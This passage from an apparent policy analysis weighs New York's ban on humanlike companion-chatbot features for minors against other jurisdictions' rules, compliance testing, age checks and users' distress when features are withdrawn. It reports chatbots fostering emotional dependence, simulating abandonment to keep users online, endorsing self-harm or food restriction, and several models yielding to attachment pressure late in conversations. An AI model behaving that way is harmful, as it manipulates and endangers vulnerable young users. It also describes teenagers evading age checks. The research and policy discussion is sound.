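The last reply is kind and useful, which shows that the law doesn't force a chatbot to ignore the girl's distress. Clause (e) allows a direct response to her feelings because she raised them herself. The reply resembles those of the transparent chatbot in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The 11- to 15-year-olds felt less close to that chatbot than to the one that said it cared. Even the transparent chatbot told the student that her decision seemed thoughtful, which an inspector could call an opinion.

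"I'm sorry to hear that" is a harder case. It literally claims an emotion, but bank clerks say it to strangers every day, and customers don't take it as a sign of affection. A company that could owe $25,000 for the phrase might remove it.

The flattery clause also became stricter as the bill progressed. CCIA's *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026), a trade group's letter to the governor, quotes earlier wording that applied only when a chatbot put flattery "over the user's safety", a condition the signed text drops. In Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' trial, flattery made adults slightly more reliant on a chatbot for advice, which gives some reason to restrict it. But the law doesn't distinguish flattery from deserved praise, such as telling the girl she is cleverer than one grade suggests if she had earned top marks all year.

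The opinion clause may have the opposite weakness. It covers replies "framed as" the chatbot's personal opinions, so a company could delete "I think" and have the chatbot state flatly that the exam was unfair. The girl would hear the same judgement with less indication that it might be wrong. In Cohn and colleagues' experiments, replacing "I" with "the system" mostly made no difference to adults, which suggests that such rewording wouldn't make a chatbot seem much less like a person.

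### Objections to the law's breadth

The Business Council, New York's main business lobby, opposed the bill in May 2026, saying it covered far more than companion chatbots, including reading tools, language-learning apps and shopping assistants. It argued that an AI tutor could break the law by telling a pupil, "I think you did a great job on that answer", and a mental health check-in tool by asking how someone feels. It also objected that the attorney general could keep adding forbidden features, and that companies would get no chance to fix a mistake before facing a penalty.

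The legislature met some of the Business Council's other objections. The signed law omits the earlier version's ban on chatbots using "I" and "me" and its provision letting injured people sue for punitive damages. Little was lost by dropping the pronoun ban, because the evidence against "I" is weak.

The objection about tutoring still has merit, though the Business Council exaggerated when it wrote that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools. A chatbot can explain fractions without pretending to be anyone's friend. But a good tutor remembers that a pupil panics in tests, and it may introduce itself as her teacher. The clauses on memory and authority figures seem to forbid both. CCIA adds that some special education tools use emotional engagement to motivate pupils. The Business Council expects poorer families to lose most if companies withdraw such tools, because they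 are more likely to use AI in place of a private tutor.

Other objections are less persuasive. CCIA warns that the ban on encouraging self-isolation could stop a chatbot from giving public health advice, such as telling a boy with flu to stay at home. An attorney general would be unwise to sue over that, though a more careful drafter would have exempted such advice. CCIA also wanted the law to protect only children under 13, which would have left out Sewell Setzer, who was 14, and Adam Raine, who was 16.

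Supporters have a good answer about the bill's scope. Common Sense Media's *Advanced AI Chatbots*, a fact sheet on the bill, points out that even more young people use general-purpose chatbots than companions, and argues that both can do the same kinds of harm. The Australian survey supports the claim about use. The fact sheet also argues that a child who starts with homework and moves on to personal matters is more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. That is plausible, and researchers could test it by comparing children who start with homework to children who start with a personal problem.

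The sponsors, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymember Alex Bores, have mostly defended the law's purpose. LaCasse quotes Gonzalez as saying it puts "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children", and Bores calls it the country's strongest law against "predatory AI algorithms". *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that pretend to be sad when young users abandon them, to keep them talking out of guilt. This is a strong case for banning guilt trips, but a much shorter law could have done that.

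Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum is mainly concerned that the law is vague, which neither reply addresses. She told LaCasse that it is "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Brinsa reports the Forum's example of a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which might be encouragement or illegal flattery. The Forum is also unsure whether a single unexpected response could make a company liable, because the law applies to behaviour "at any point" in an interaction.

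The law already allows the attorney general to issue rules, which could settle much of this by defining flattery, listing acceptable expressions of sympathy and explaining how to count violations. Without such rules, a cautious company has a reason to make its chatbot colder than the legislature intended, or to turn minors away altogether.

### Narrower bans in other states

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Most of the laws cover only chatbots that have humanlike features and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Most also require companies to take "reasonable measures" to protect minors from sexual content, manipulative ways of prolonging use, and emotional dependency.

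Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 both take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's law. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that the Washington and Oregon laws prohibit using certain manipulative tactics on minors, including reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment. A chatbot that offers points for coming back every day uses a reward loop. Washington also requires companies to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whether the user is a minor or an adult. Under Oregon's law, companies must provide further intervention, based on clinical best practice, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources.

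The law in Seattle or Portland would likely let a chatbot tell the girl who failed her exam that its heart was breaking, since that sentence alone isn't a trick to keep her online. But it would not let the chatbot accuse her of abandoning it when she went to bed.

Under this narrower approach, companies know roughly what to remove, and few people would defend the banned tactics. But if attachment itself harms teenagers, this approach leaves most of the cause in place. In Telari and colleagues' experiments, a warm and empathetic style was enough to make adults feel closer to a chatbot, without threats or rewards. Someone who thinks only manipulation is harmful should prefer Washington's rules, but concern about the bond itself is more reason to accept New York's broader ones.

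State laws also differ in how much leeway they give companies. California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, generally requires reasonable measures against harmful behaviour, along with risk assessments and independent audits. Brinsa points out that a company can cite this process when something goes wrong, whereas New York's law offers none. Connecticut's law is stricter in another way. It bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if they could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Users can get most language models to say almost anything if they try for long enough, so a strict reading might bar minors from many companion chatbots.

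### China's rule against dependence

China's Interim Measures treat emotional dependence as a problem for adults as well as children. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and communication style and sustain emotional interaction with the user. Customer service, question-answering tools and work assistants are exempt if they don't involve sustained emotional interaction.

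Just Security describes several duties that protect users of all ages. Companies may not cater to users so much that the users become dependent or addicted, or their real relationships suffer. They must warn users who show signs of overdependence, and they must submit a safety assessment to regulators when they launch a service or when it passes a million registered users. Companies also may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative.

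The evidence partly supports extending these laws to adults. The best evidence that relationship-seeking increases attachment comes from adults, so a law that protects only minors leaves out the group in which researchers have measured the effect. But Kirk and colleagues found no harm, on average, to those adults' mental health. Adults can also reasonably claim a freedom to choose their companions that a 13-year-old can't.

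China's rule is vague too, since it leaves companies to judge what counts as sustained emotional interaction. Three of the largest, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, removed user-built characters from Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao but kept their general-purpose assistants. This was easy to do, but an assistant with no character can still become someone's confidant. Just Security also notes that the safety assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, even though the rule is designed to prevent it.

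ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its companion app. Only four characters remain in the app's mode for minors: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a classical Chinese tutor and a homework helper. Chinese regulators presumably see these as safe. In New York, a chatbot that played an English teacher could violate the clauses on both human characters and authority figures.

Regulators would also need different evidence to enforce the two laws. New York's law concerns what a chatbot writes, so an inspector could in principle check compliance by reading transcripts. Chinese regulators would have to follow a service's users over time, preferably with a comparison group, to find out whether it makes them dependent.

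### Testing whether a chatbot complies

No inspector can read millions of conversations, so companies and regulators will probably rely on automated tests. In the simplest kind, researchers send a chatbot a set of messages and score each reply. INTIMA, a test by Kaffee and colleagues, has 368 messages covering 31 kinds of behaviour, and it sorts replies into those that encourage companionship, those that maintain a boundary and neutral ones. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) reports that replies encouraging companionship were the most common in the five models tested, which included GPT-5 mini and Claude 4.

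Testing single replies can give a misleadingly good result. Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in one reply out of 100, purely at random. It would score 99 per cent on a test of single replies. But the chance of at least one violation in a conversation with 60 replies would be:

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45 per cent

Real lapses don't occur at random, and many appear only later in a conversation. AnthroBench, by Ibrahim and colleagues, has a simulated user hold five-turn conversations with a model (a turn is one message and one reply) and checks for 14 humanlike behaviours. For nine of the 14, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn. After a model behaved in a humanlike way, it was more likely to do so again in the next turn. A study with 1,101 people supported the test's measurements. But the simulated user doesn't press for affection, so the test probably understates how much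 humanlike behaviour a lonely user could elicit.

In CoMPASS, Singh and colleagues tested models under pressure by having the language model Claude Sonnet 4 play four adult users, including a 22-year-old student and a recently widowed man of 58. Each user began with an ordinary request. In the control conversations, the user stayed on ordinary terms with the chatbot. In the others, the user increasingly treated it as a person, expressed love for it, relied on it for decisions, or did all three. The tests covered eight models and produced 800 conversations of up to 12 turns.

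Two language models then scored every reply on seven signals, from 0 (maintains a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the bond). The signals include the AI accepting that it has a mind, returning affection, raising emotions unprompted, and presenting itself as a substitute for people.

| Model | Average score, all conversations (0–3) | Change per turn in accepting humanlike qualities, with all three pressures |
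|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | +0.01 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | +0.34 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 | +0.29 |
| Grok Fast (older) | 0.99 | +0.22 |

The last column shows why test length matters. Gemini 3 Flash and the Grok models often looked acceptable at first but later gave in to the pressure. Late in one conversation, Gemini told the simulated widower, "you are never 'gone' from my perspective". Under all three pressures, the overall scores of Gemini 3 Flash and the Grok models had passed 1.5 by the twelfth turn, while those of both Claude models stayed below 0.5.

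Models of different sizes from the same company scored similarly, so Singh and colleagues think the difference comes from how companies train their models after the initial learning from text. If they are right, companies can do a lot to comply with a feature ban. The researchers chose models that were free to use in April 2026, and companies have released newer ones since, so the table does not reliably show which chatbot is best now.

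The scores are too unreliable to use as evidence in court. The main judge was also Claude Sonnet 4, and Claude models came out best. The second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in nearly the same order, which makes simple favouritism unlikely. But it almost never gave a 0, and by its scores the worst model was 2.4 times as bad as the best, compared with 7.1 times by the main judge's. In 10 of 24 planned comparisons, the two judges' results differed on whether pressure had significantly raised a model's score. A regulator could use CoMPASS to decide which companies to investigate, but it would need people to read the replies before fining anyone.

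CoMPASS also doesn't match New York's law very closely. None of its signals covers opinions or flattery as such. It generally scores routine sympathy for a distressed user as 1, which counts as neutral, but the law might ban saying "I'm sorry to hear that." All four simulated users are adults, because the researchers thought judging replies to a minor by a different standard would confuse the results. Each conversation is a single session, so the test can't detect a breach of the memory clause.

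The finished product needs testing as well as the model behind it. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026), simulated users with problems such as depression and eating disorders talked to Replika through its ordinary website. They began with getting-to-know-you conversations, because companion apps often behave differently on a new account. A language model classed 15.2 per cent of 1,674 replies as harmful. The share was 62.5 per cent when simulated users with eating disorders discussed ways of making up for having eaten.

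The researchers chose high-risk situations, so 15.2 per cent isn't the rate in everyday use. Replika often went along with talk of self-harm or food restriction, and its most common emotional tones were curiosity and caring, so a test for only cruel or explicit language could miss many of these replies. Companies therefore need to test compliance with the clauses on humanlike behaviour and those on dangerous content in the same conversations.

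In a useful test for New York, an investigator would open an account as a 15-year-old, confide something, and return the next day to see whether the chatbot used it. The investigator would let conversations run for an hour, and would make ordinary requests for comfort as well as try to provoke declarations of love. The attorney general would also have to decide how many failures to tolerate, because no company can guarantee that a language model will never tell a child it is proud of her.

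## Restricting access by age

A company can't follow a feature ban for minors unless it knows which users are minors. Some companies and governments use the same information to keep minors away from a chatbot altogether. Age checks can tell most children from most adults, but they often misjudge people close to 18. Some teenagers also get past the checks or move to services that barely check.

### Barring, restricting and asking parents

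Once a company has an idea of a user's age, it can bar minors, give them a restricted version, or let them in if a parent agrees.

In October 2025, after several lawsuits over harm to children, Character.AI announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reports that in the meantime the company limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit. The change affected about 10 per cent of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Teenagers can no longer talk to characters, but a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, explains that they can still make videos, stories and streams with them. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* adds that they could still read their old chats.

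The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Congress, would bar minors from AI companions. Senator Hawley's office reports in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reports that the bill would also require every chatbot to verify its users' ages, so adults would have to pass a check even to get help with a spreadsheet. Civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

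OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT but gives them a restricted version. In September 2025, the month after Adam Raine's parents sued, the company said it would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025). It now predicts users' ages and places those it takes for minors in an "under-18 experience" that filters content it considers harmful. This description comes from *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) by ITIF, a technology think tank that opposes age checks for everyone. The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) would require a restricted version for minors. As introduced, it would direct regulators to bar chatbots from offering minors rewards for frequent use, most push notifications, and typing bubbles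 that imitate a person writing.

Meta bars teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves, ITIF reports. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require parents' involvement much more widely. Children would need a family account to use a chatbot, and teenagers would need a parent's verifiable consent. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, calls this a one-size-fits-all mandate. ITIF also objects that the bill would collect logs of children's conversations, which could endanger children whose parents don't have their best interests at heart. For example, a boy may not want his father to see that he asked a chatbot whether he is gay.

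None of these federal bills is law. The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously sent the CHATBOT Act to the full Senate in August 2026 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*). It amended the bill first, and advanced an amended Youth AI Privacy Act at the same meeting (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). Roll Call reported on 9 October 2026 that lawmakers had yet to agree on competing online protection bills (*Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*).

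In June 2026, UK ministers said they would bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic roleplay, and require general chatbots to verify that a user is over 18 before turning on sexually explicit features. *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, notes critics' objection that these measures could miss general companion apps, which can also foster emotional dependency. For schools, the UK's Department for Education already takes a different approach, telling developers not to make AI products that imply emotions or try to form personal relationships with users.

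Australia's rules also focus on content. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material away from under-18s, and chatbots that could produce such material must check users' ages. A companion chatbot that told a 15-year-old it loved her, with no sexual content, would not obviously break these rules.

### How the checks work

The cheapest way to check users' ages is to ask them to enter a date of birth or tick a box confirming they are old enough. A 14-year-old can pass this check by entering an earlier birth year. An undated page on Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, says Character.AI relies on this method and warns that users can easily enter a false age.

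A company can also infer age from behaviour. Typically, it trains a model to distinguish minors from adults using accounts whose owners' ages it knows, then uses the model to score every other account. Accounts that score above a cut-off get the teenage settings. OpenAI's signals include how long an account has existed and the times of day when its owner is active. Character.AI at first estimated users' ages from the type of character they chose, according to EMARKETER. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company planned to combine its own model with outside tools such as Persona.

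Age inference requires no action from most users, but it can misjudge their age based on their interests. A 35-year-old who likes anime characters might be classified as a teenager, and a 15-year-old who mostly discusses Roman history might be classified as an adult. The model also has very little information about new accounts.

For facial age estimation, the user takes a selfie. The software usually checks that the camera is pointing at a live face rather than a photo. A model trained on pictures of people of known ages then estimates the user's age, and the service compares the estimate with a cut-off. This doesn't require identifying the person. ITIF says that adults whom OpenAI has wrongly placed in the teenage version of ChatGPT can use a selfie to get out of it.

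In a document check, the user submits a passport or driving licence, and software looks for signs of forgery and reads the date of birth. It often also compares the photo with a new selfie, so that a child can't use someone else's ID. ITIF considers ID checks more accurate than asking users their age, but more invasive, and points out that some adults have no government ID.

### Errors close to 18

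Age estimates based on faces are least reliable for people close to the age limit. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency that tests such software, reported an average error of 3.1 years on a set of visa photos, down from 4.3 years in 2014. Newer software may be more accurate.

To see what an error of that size means, suppose that the mistakes follow a bell curve and are as often too high as too low. The standard deviation would then be:

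3.1 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 3.9 years

With a cut-off of 18, the software would classify about 30 per cent of people who had just turned 16 as adults. Raising the cut-off to 25 would reduce that to about 1 per cent, but about 78 per cent of 22-year-olds would then have to prove their age in some other way.

This trade-off helps to interpret the 99.3 per cent success rate on 13- to 17-year-olds that ITIF's report cites for Yoti, a large age estimation company. In its published results, Yoti counts an estimate as a success if it puts the teenager under 25. That test suits a shop that asks anyone who looks under 25 for ID, but it doesn't show how often the software can tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

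The Australian government tested many companies' products in its Age Assurance Technology Trial. The broadcaster ABC reported in June 2025 that, in early tests on school students, face scans came within 18 months of the true age in 85 per cent of cases. Errors larger than that are enough to make a 17-year-old look like an adult. The trial's final report concluded that age checks could work but that no single method suited every service.

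Outsiders can use a set of photographs to test software that estimates age from faces. To test software that infers age from behaviour, they would need the company's private records and its users' true ages, so the public depends much more on what the company chooses to publish.

### A million users

Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 10 per cent are minors, about the same share as at Character.AI. If its age check missed 10 per cent of the minors and mistook 5 per cent of the adults for minors, it would misclassify 10,000 minors and 45,000 adults. These error rates are invented for illustration.

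Minors let through: 100,000 × 0.10 = 10,000

Adults restricted: 900,000 × 0.05 = 45,000

| | Full version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Adults | 855,000 | 45,000 |

A third of the people in the restricted version are adults, even though the check correctly identifies 95 per cent of adults. At a service where only 3 per cent of users were minors, the same check would restrict more adults (48,500) than minors (27,000).

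Letting people appeal helps adults who were wrongly restricted but can undo some of the protection for minors. Suppose anyone can appeal with a selfie, and the selfie check wrongly passes one minor in ten. If all 90,000 restricted minors appealed, another 9,000 would get the full version, almost doubling the number of minors who have it.

The harm from misjudging a user's age depends on what the company restricts. If OpenAI mistakes an adult for a teenager, she gets a filtered chatbot until she verifies her age with a selfie. Character.AI removes open-ended chat, which may distress an adult who is attached to a character as much as it does the teenagers the company meant to exclude.

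### What New York requires

New York's S9051B allows the listed humanlike features only for users whom a company has verified as adults, so a company can't avoid the law by never asking about age.

Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a user's stated age counts only if the user claims to be a minor. A girl who types that she is 15 gets the restricted version, but if she types that she is 25, the company has to check her age. Restricting users who say they are minors would help teenagers like the Reddit user whose chatbot continued its sexual advances after learning that the user was underage. The CHAT Act 2.0, a federal bill, would rely on self-reported age, according to ITIF.

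The attorney general can write detailed rules on age checks. Until any take effect, a company may use any reasonable method that guards against circumvention and keeps as little of the collected information as is reasonable. It must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government ID or let the user stay anonymous to the company. Estimating age from a face would meet that condition, and so might an ID check by an outside firm that tells the company only that the user is over 18.

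The law defines a covered minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, so a company that ran a proper check would probably not be liable if a 16-year-old passed it. In the million-user example, 10,000 minors would pass the check.

If the 16-year-old then mentions her tenth-grade homework, the chatbot has processed the message, but a court would have to decide whether the company therefore knows her age. The Youth AI Privacy Act, as introduced, would be stricter, because it also covers knowledge that the circumstances fairly imply.

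More adults in New York may end up with the restricted version because they refuse the age check than because it makes a mistake. If a fifth of the 900,000 adults in the example refused, 180,000 would get the restricted version, four times as many as the check would restrict by mistake.

### Getting past the checks

The evidence on how teenagers get past chatbots' age checks is mostly anecdotal. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, calls the service's enforcement weak and says people can easily sign up with a false age. This observation, like the Welsh government's warning, may mostly concern the old date-of-birth question. Neither shows how many teenagers can get past the system Character.AI announced in October 2025.

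Many smaller services barely check users' ages. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reviewed dozens of companion and roleplay sites and found that many required no verifiable proof of age, and users often only had to tick a box.

Children can get around even an accurate age check. ITIF notes that they can avoid time limits by using a parent's or friend's account, and the same method works against an age limit once the account's owner has passed the check. A teenager in Brooklyn could also use a VPN, which hides a user's location, to appear to be in New Jersey, where New York's law doesn't apply.

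Social media is an imperfect analogy. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026) reports what children said about a ban on under-age accounts. A 12-year-old described a notice that returned every few days and threatened to ban the account of anyone who didn't verify their age. Another child had given TikTok their real age and wasn't affected. Many thought companies were enforcing the ban only superficially, and they knew they could still use TikTok and YouTube without an account. A chatbot that answers people who haven't logged in would leave a similar gap, unless it gave all of them the restricted version.

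### Moving to other services

After Character.AI ended open-ended chat for teenagers, many of them asked on Reddit for alternatives, and small developers sought out these users. Dennis Colley, who launched a site called HereHaven in January 2026, told the Bureau, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." He said his core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old. Noé Campo built Seewa AI in three weeks and keeps a list of over 40 Reddit pages for promoting it. Minh Luong said that OpenCharacter gained its first 10,000 users through his Reddit comments and a handful of paid TikTok influencers, and that users came from Character.AI communities "almost immediately".

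Some of these services are much worse than the one the teenagers left. Among the sites it reviewed, the Bureau found characters built around incest, coercion and self-harm, including a popular one that was looking for a "perfect suicide partner". OpenCharacter let users connect AI models that had no safety guardrails. Campo built a system that emails users who have been away for several days messages such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" That email combines a claimed feeling with something the user confided, so a teenager who moved to Campo would encounter the behaviour that New York wants to ban.

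The interviews show that developers recruited Character.AI's users, but they don't show how many teenagers moved. Character.AI's restriction affected about two million people. OpenCharacter's 100,000 users would equal 5 per cent of that number even if all of them were displaced teenagers, which they surely aren't. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users. Other teenagers may have gone to the big uncensored services, switched to ChatGPT, lied about their age or stopped using chatbots. Nobody appears to have tracked a group of them.

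CMS warns that an outright ban risks pushing children towards products with weaker safeguards. Whether such a ban still reduces harm overall depends on how many move and how much worse the new services are. As a rough model, say that each teenager suffers one unit of harm on the original service and *h* units on the alternative. A share *m* of them move, and the rest stop using companions. The ban then reduces total harm if:

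*m* × *h* < 1

If the alternatives are four times as harmful, the ban helps as long as fewer than a quarter of the teenagers move to them. The model leaves out any benefits the teenagers lose. It also adds up harm across teenagers, but a modest improvement for most might not make up for the harm to one who finds the suicide partner.

Governments can also act against the new services. In June 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, was investigating a larger companion service over its age checks. But regulators have difficulty keeping up with sites that one person can build in three weeks. Developers also have a reason not to check ages. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a roleplay app from Romania with his wife, told the Bureau that stronger age verification would only drive users away. Cristina López G, who co-wrote a report on harmful chatbots, says some users already teach each other to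 build chatbots without safeguards.

### Privacy costs

An age check aimed at children also affects adults, because a company has to check everyone to find out who is a child. Namvarpour and colleagues' study of Reddit posts quotes a user who left a platform after it put them in a restricted mode and asked to verify their face. The user was afraid of being hacked or identified.

That fear is reasonable. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and sex lives, so a leak that linked an account to a passport could be far more damaging than one that showed who had bought beer. In October 2025 Discord, a messaging platform, said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor used such photos to review appeals about users' ages.

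Companies can reduce the risk by collecting less data. An outside firm can do the check and report only whether the user is over 18. New York's rule on deleting age-check data also leaves less for a hacker to steal. Fewer people have to send a selfie or a document if the company infers age from behaviour. In the million-user example, only the 135,000 people in the restricted version would have a reason to send one, whereas a universal document check would require one from all million users. But inferring age requires the company to study every user's habits, which is harder for users to refuse than a request for a selfie.

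Users usually can't check whether a service keeps its promise of privacy. Seewa AI told its users that their conversations were encrypted and stayed between them and their companion, but Campo was reading the conversations. A teenager who leaves a large service to avoid a face scan could end up revealing much more to a stranger.

ITIF's alternative would spare adults from age checks. Phones and computers would have a "child flag", which a parent could switch on once for each device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to look for the flag and block users whose devices had it switched on. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) defines an "age signal", machine-readable information on whether a user has turned 18, which could serve a similar purpose.

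The flag would work only if parents switched it on. In the Australian survey, fewer than half of the parents whose child had used a companion knew about the use, and parents who don't know have less reason to change a setting. A teenager using a cousin's old phone would also look like an adult. The flag alone would probably not satisfy New York's law, because its absence doesn't show that a user is over 18. It could still identify some minors without requiring anyone to send a selfie.

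## What happens when attached users lose a feature or their access

Suppose a girl has confided in the same chatbot character for a year. A feature ban might stop it from saying it missed her, while an age restriction might end her access entirely. Companies have already made both kinds of change, sometimes overnight, and many users were badly upset. But most of the evidence on their reactions comes from public posts, which over-represent the most attached users, and most of the people studied were adults or of unknown age.

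Researchers sometimes treat these losses as natural experiments, in which something outside their control changes conditions for some people but not others. The comparison is usually incomplete because there is no similar group of users who kept the feature or their access.

### Replika turns cold

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide without warning. Users whose companions used to flirt back now got the reply "let's change the subject". In late March the company restored the feature for users who had joined before February.

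De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Some of the seemingly positive posts were ironic or shared ways round the filter. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of all posts. Many more (321) mentioned refunds.

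The forums did not become more negative at the same time of year in 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can easily explain the reaction. But there was no comparison group of users who kept the feature, and the people who posted in February may not be the ones who posted in January. The posts therefore can't show whether anyone's mental health got worse or people who were already unwell started writing about it. The 3,784 people who posted would be only about 0.15 per cent of Replika's 2.5 million active users.

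To test cause and effect, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 adult users of companion apps to imagine an update. One group imagined that the companion became cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together, and the other imagined that it stayed the same. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original companion. The table shows how much participants expected to mourn, on a scale from 0 to 100.

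| | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |
| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |

The cold companion resembles what a teenager might experience if a company complied clumsily with a feature ban. Participants were only predicting how they would feel. The option to go back reduced the mourning they expected, but they still expected to mourn much more than if nothing had changed. When nothing had changed, the option slightly increased expected mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

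Replika's users lost a feature, and their companions also began turning them down. A chatbot that has to stop professing love could do so more kindly, for example by explaining that the company has changed the rules and that the user did nothing wrong. Nobody appears to have tested whether this would help.

### GPT-4o and other withdrawals

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for over a year, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

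*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment and 13 per cent practical dependence, such as work built around the model. One user wished for a chance to say goodbye to "Hugh". Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to demand rights (27.7 against 14.9 per cent), but not detectably more likely to express grief. Giving users a say might therefore reduce their anger more than their sadness. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their feelings in a public campaign.

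Users protested a second time despite two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the final retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent cited trust or the relationship, and 28 per cent said that nothing else was equivalent. Only about 2 per cent of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives. Users who had happily moved to another model had little reason to use the hashtag, so this doesn't show that few users switched.

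GPT-4o's retirement is a poor test of what a feature ban would do, because the whole model changed. Users may have missed its warmth, its writing or its familiar manner. Many called its successors cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and concluded that the models' empathy had not changed. If that is right, keeping a chatbot equally empathetic may not be enough to make it feel like the same companion.

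*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison, covering 19 withdrawals and other changes. It uses 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after, and adjusts for trends in forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased as soon as the changes took effect. Several kinds of distress, including suicidal expression and loneliness, rose more when users lost something that had sustained their relationship with the AI.

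This is good evidence that distress extends beyond Replika and GPT-4o, but it probably overstates how often changes cause distress. Except where users lost their companion altogether, Do and colleagues included only changes that already had a documented negative reaction. They also used automated classifiers to assess the posts, and two weeks is too short to show whether the distress lasted.

### Teenagers after Character.AI closed its chats

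Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s is the closest precedent for an age restriction, but there is much less evidence about it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban much needed but report that several users described it as "absolute hell".

Namvarpour and colleagues found similar complaints about age limits in Reddit posts apparently written by teenagers. One user had relied on an app to manage their mental health and could no longer use it because they were a minor. Others accepted that companies should block sexual material for younger users but objected to losing comfort and creative writing as well. Users also wanted alternatives and time to adjust.

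Some teenagers looked for other services, but others may have slept more or seen more of their friends. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* mentions reports of teenagers using Character.AI for up to seven hours a day, so the closure could have freed a lot of time. No published study appears to have measured how they spent that time.

Relief is especially hard to find in this kind of evidence, because a boy who is glad to have lost access has little reason to say so in a fan forum. In two forums about the harms of AI, Zhu and colleagues classed 153 posts as mainly about relapse, recovery and support. So some users do want to stop, but their ages are unknown, and someone who wants to stop may still resent being forced to.

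The clearest case involving children is Moxie, a robot for five- to ten-year-olds whose maker ran out of money. Do and colleagues cite a case study in which the shutdown placed a heavy emotional and technical burden on families. Losing a robot that sits in a child's bedroom may be harder than losing an app, and these children were much younger than most Character.AI users.

New York's law could provide a better natural experiment, because it doesn't apply to teenagers in New Jersey. Researchers could ask teenage users in both states about their mood, sleep and time with friends, before and after the law takes effect. The first survey would have to take place by the end of 2026, and the comparison would fail if companies changed their chatbots nationwide.

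### Losses that seem reversible

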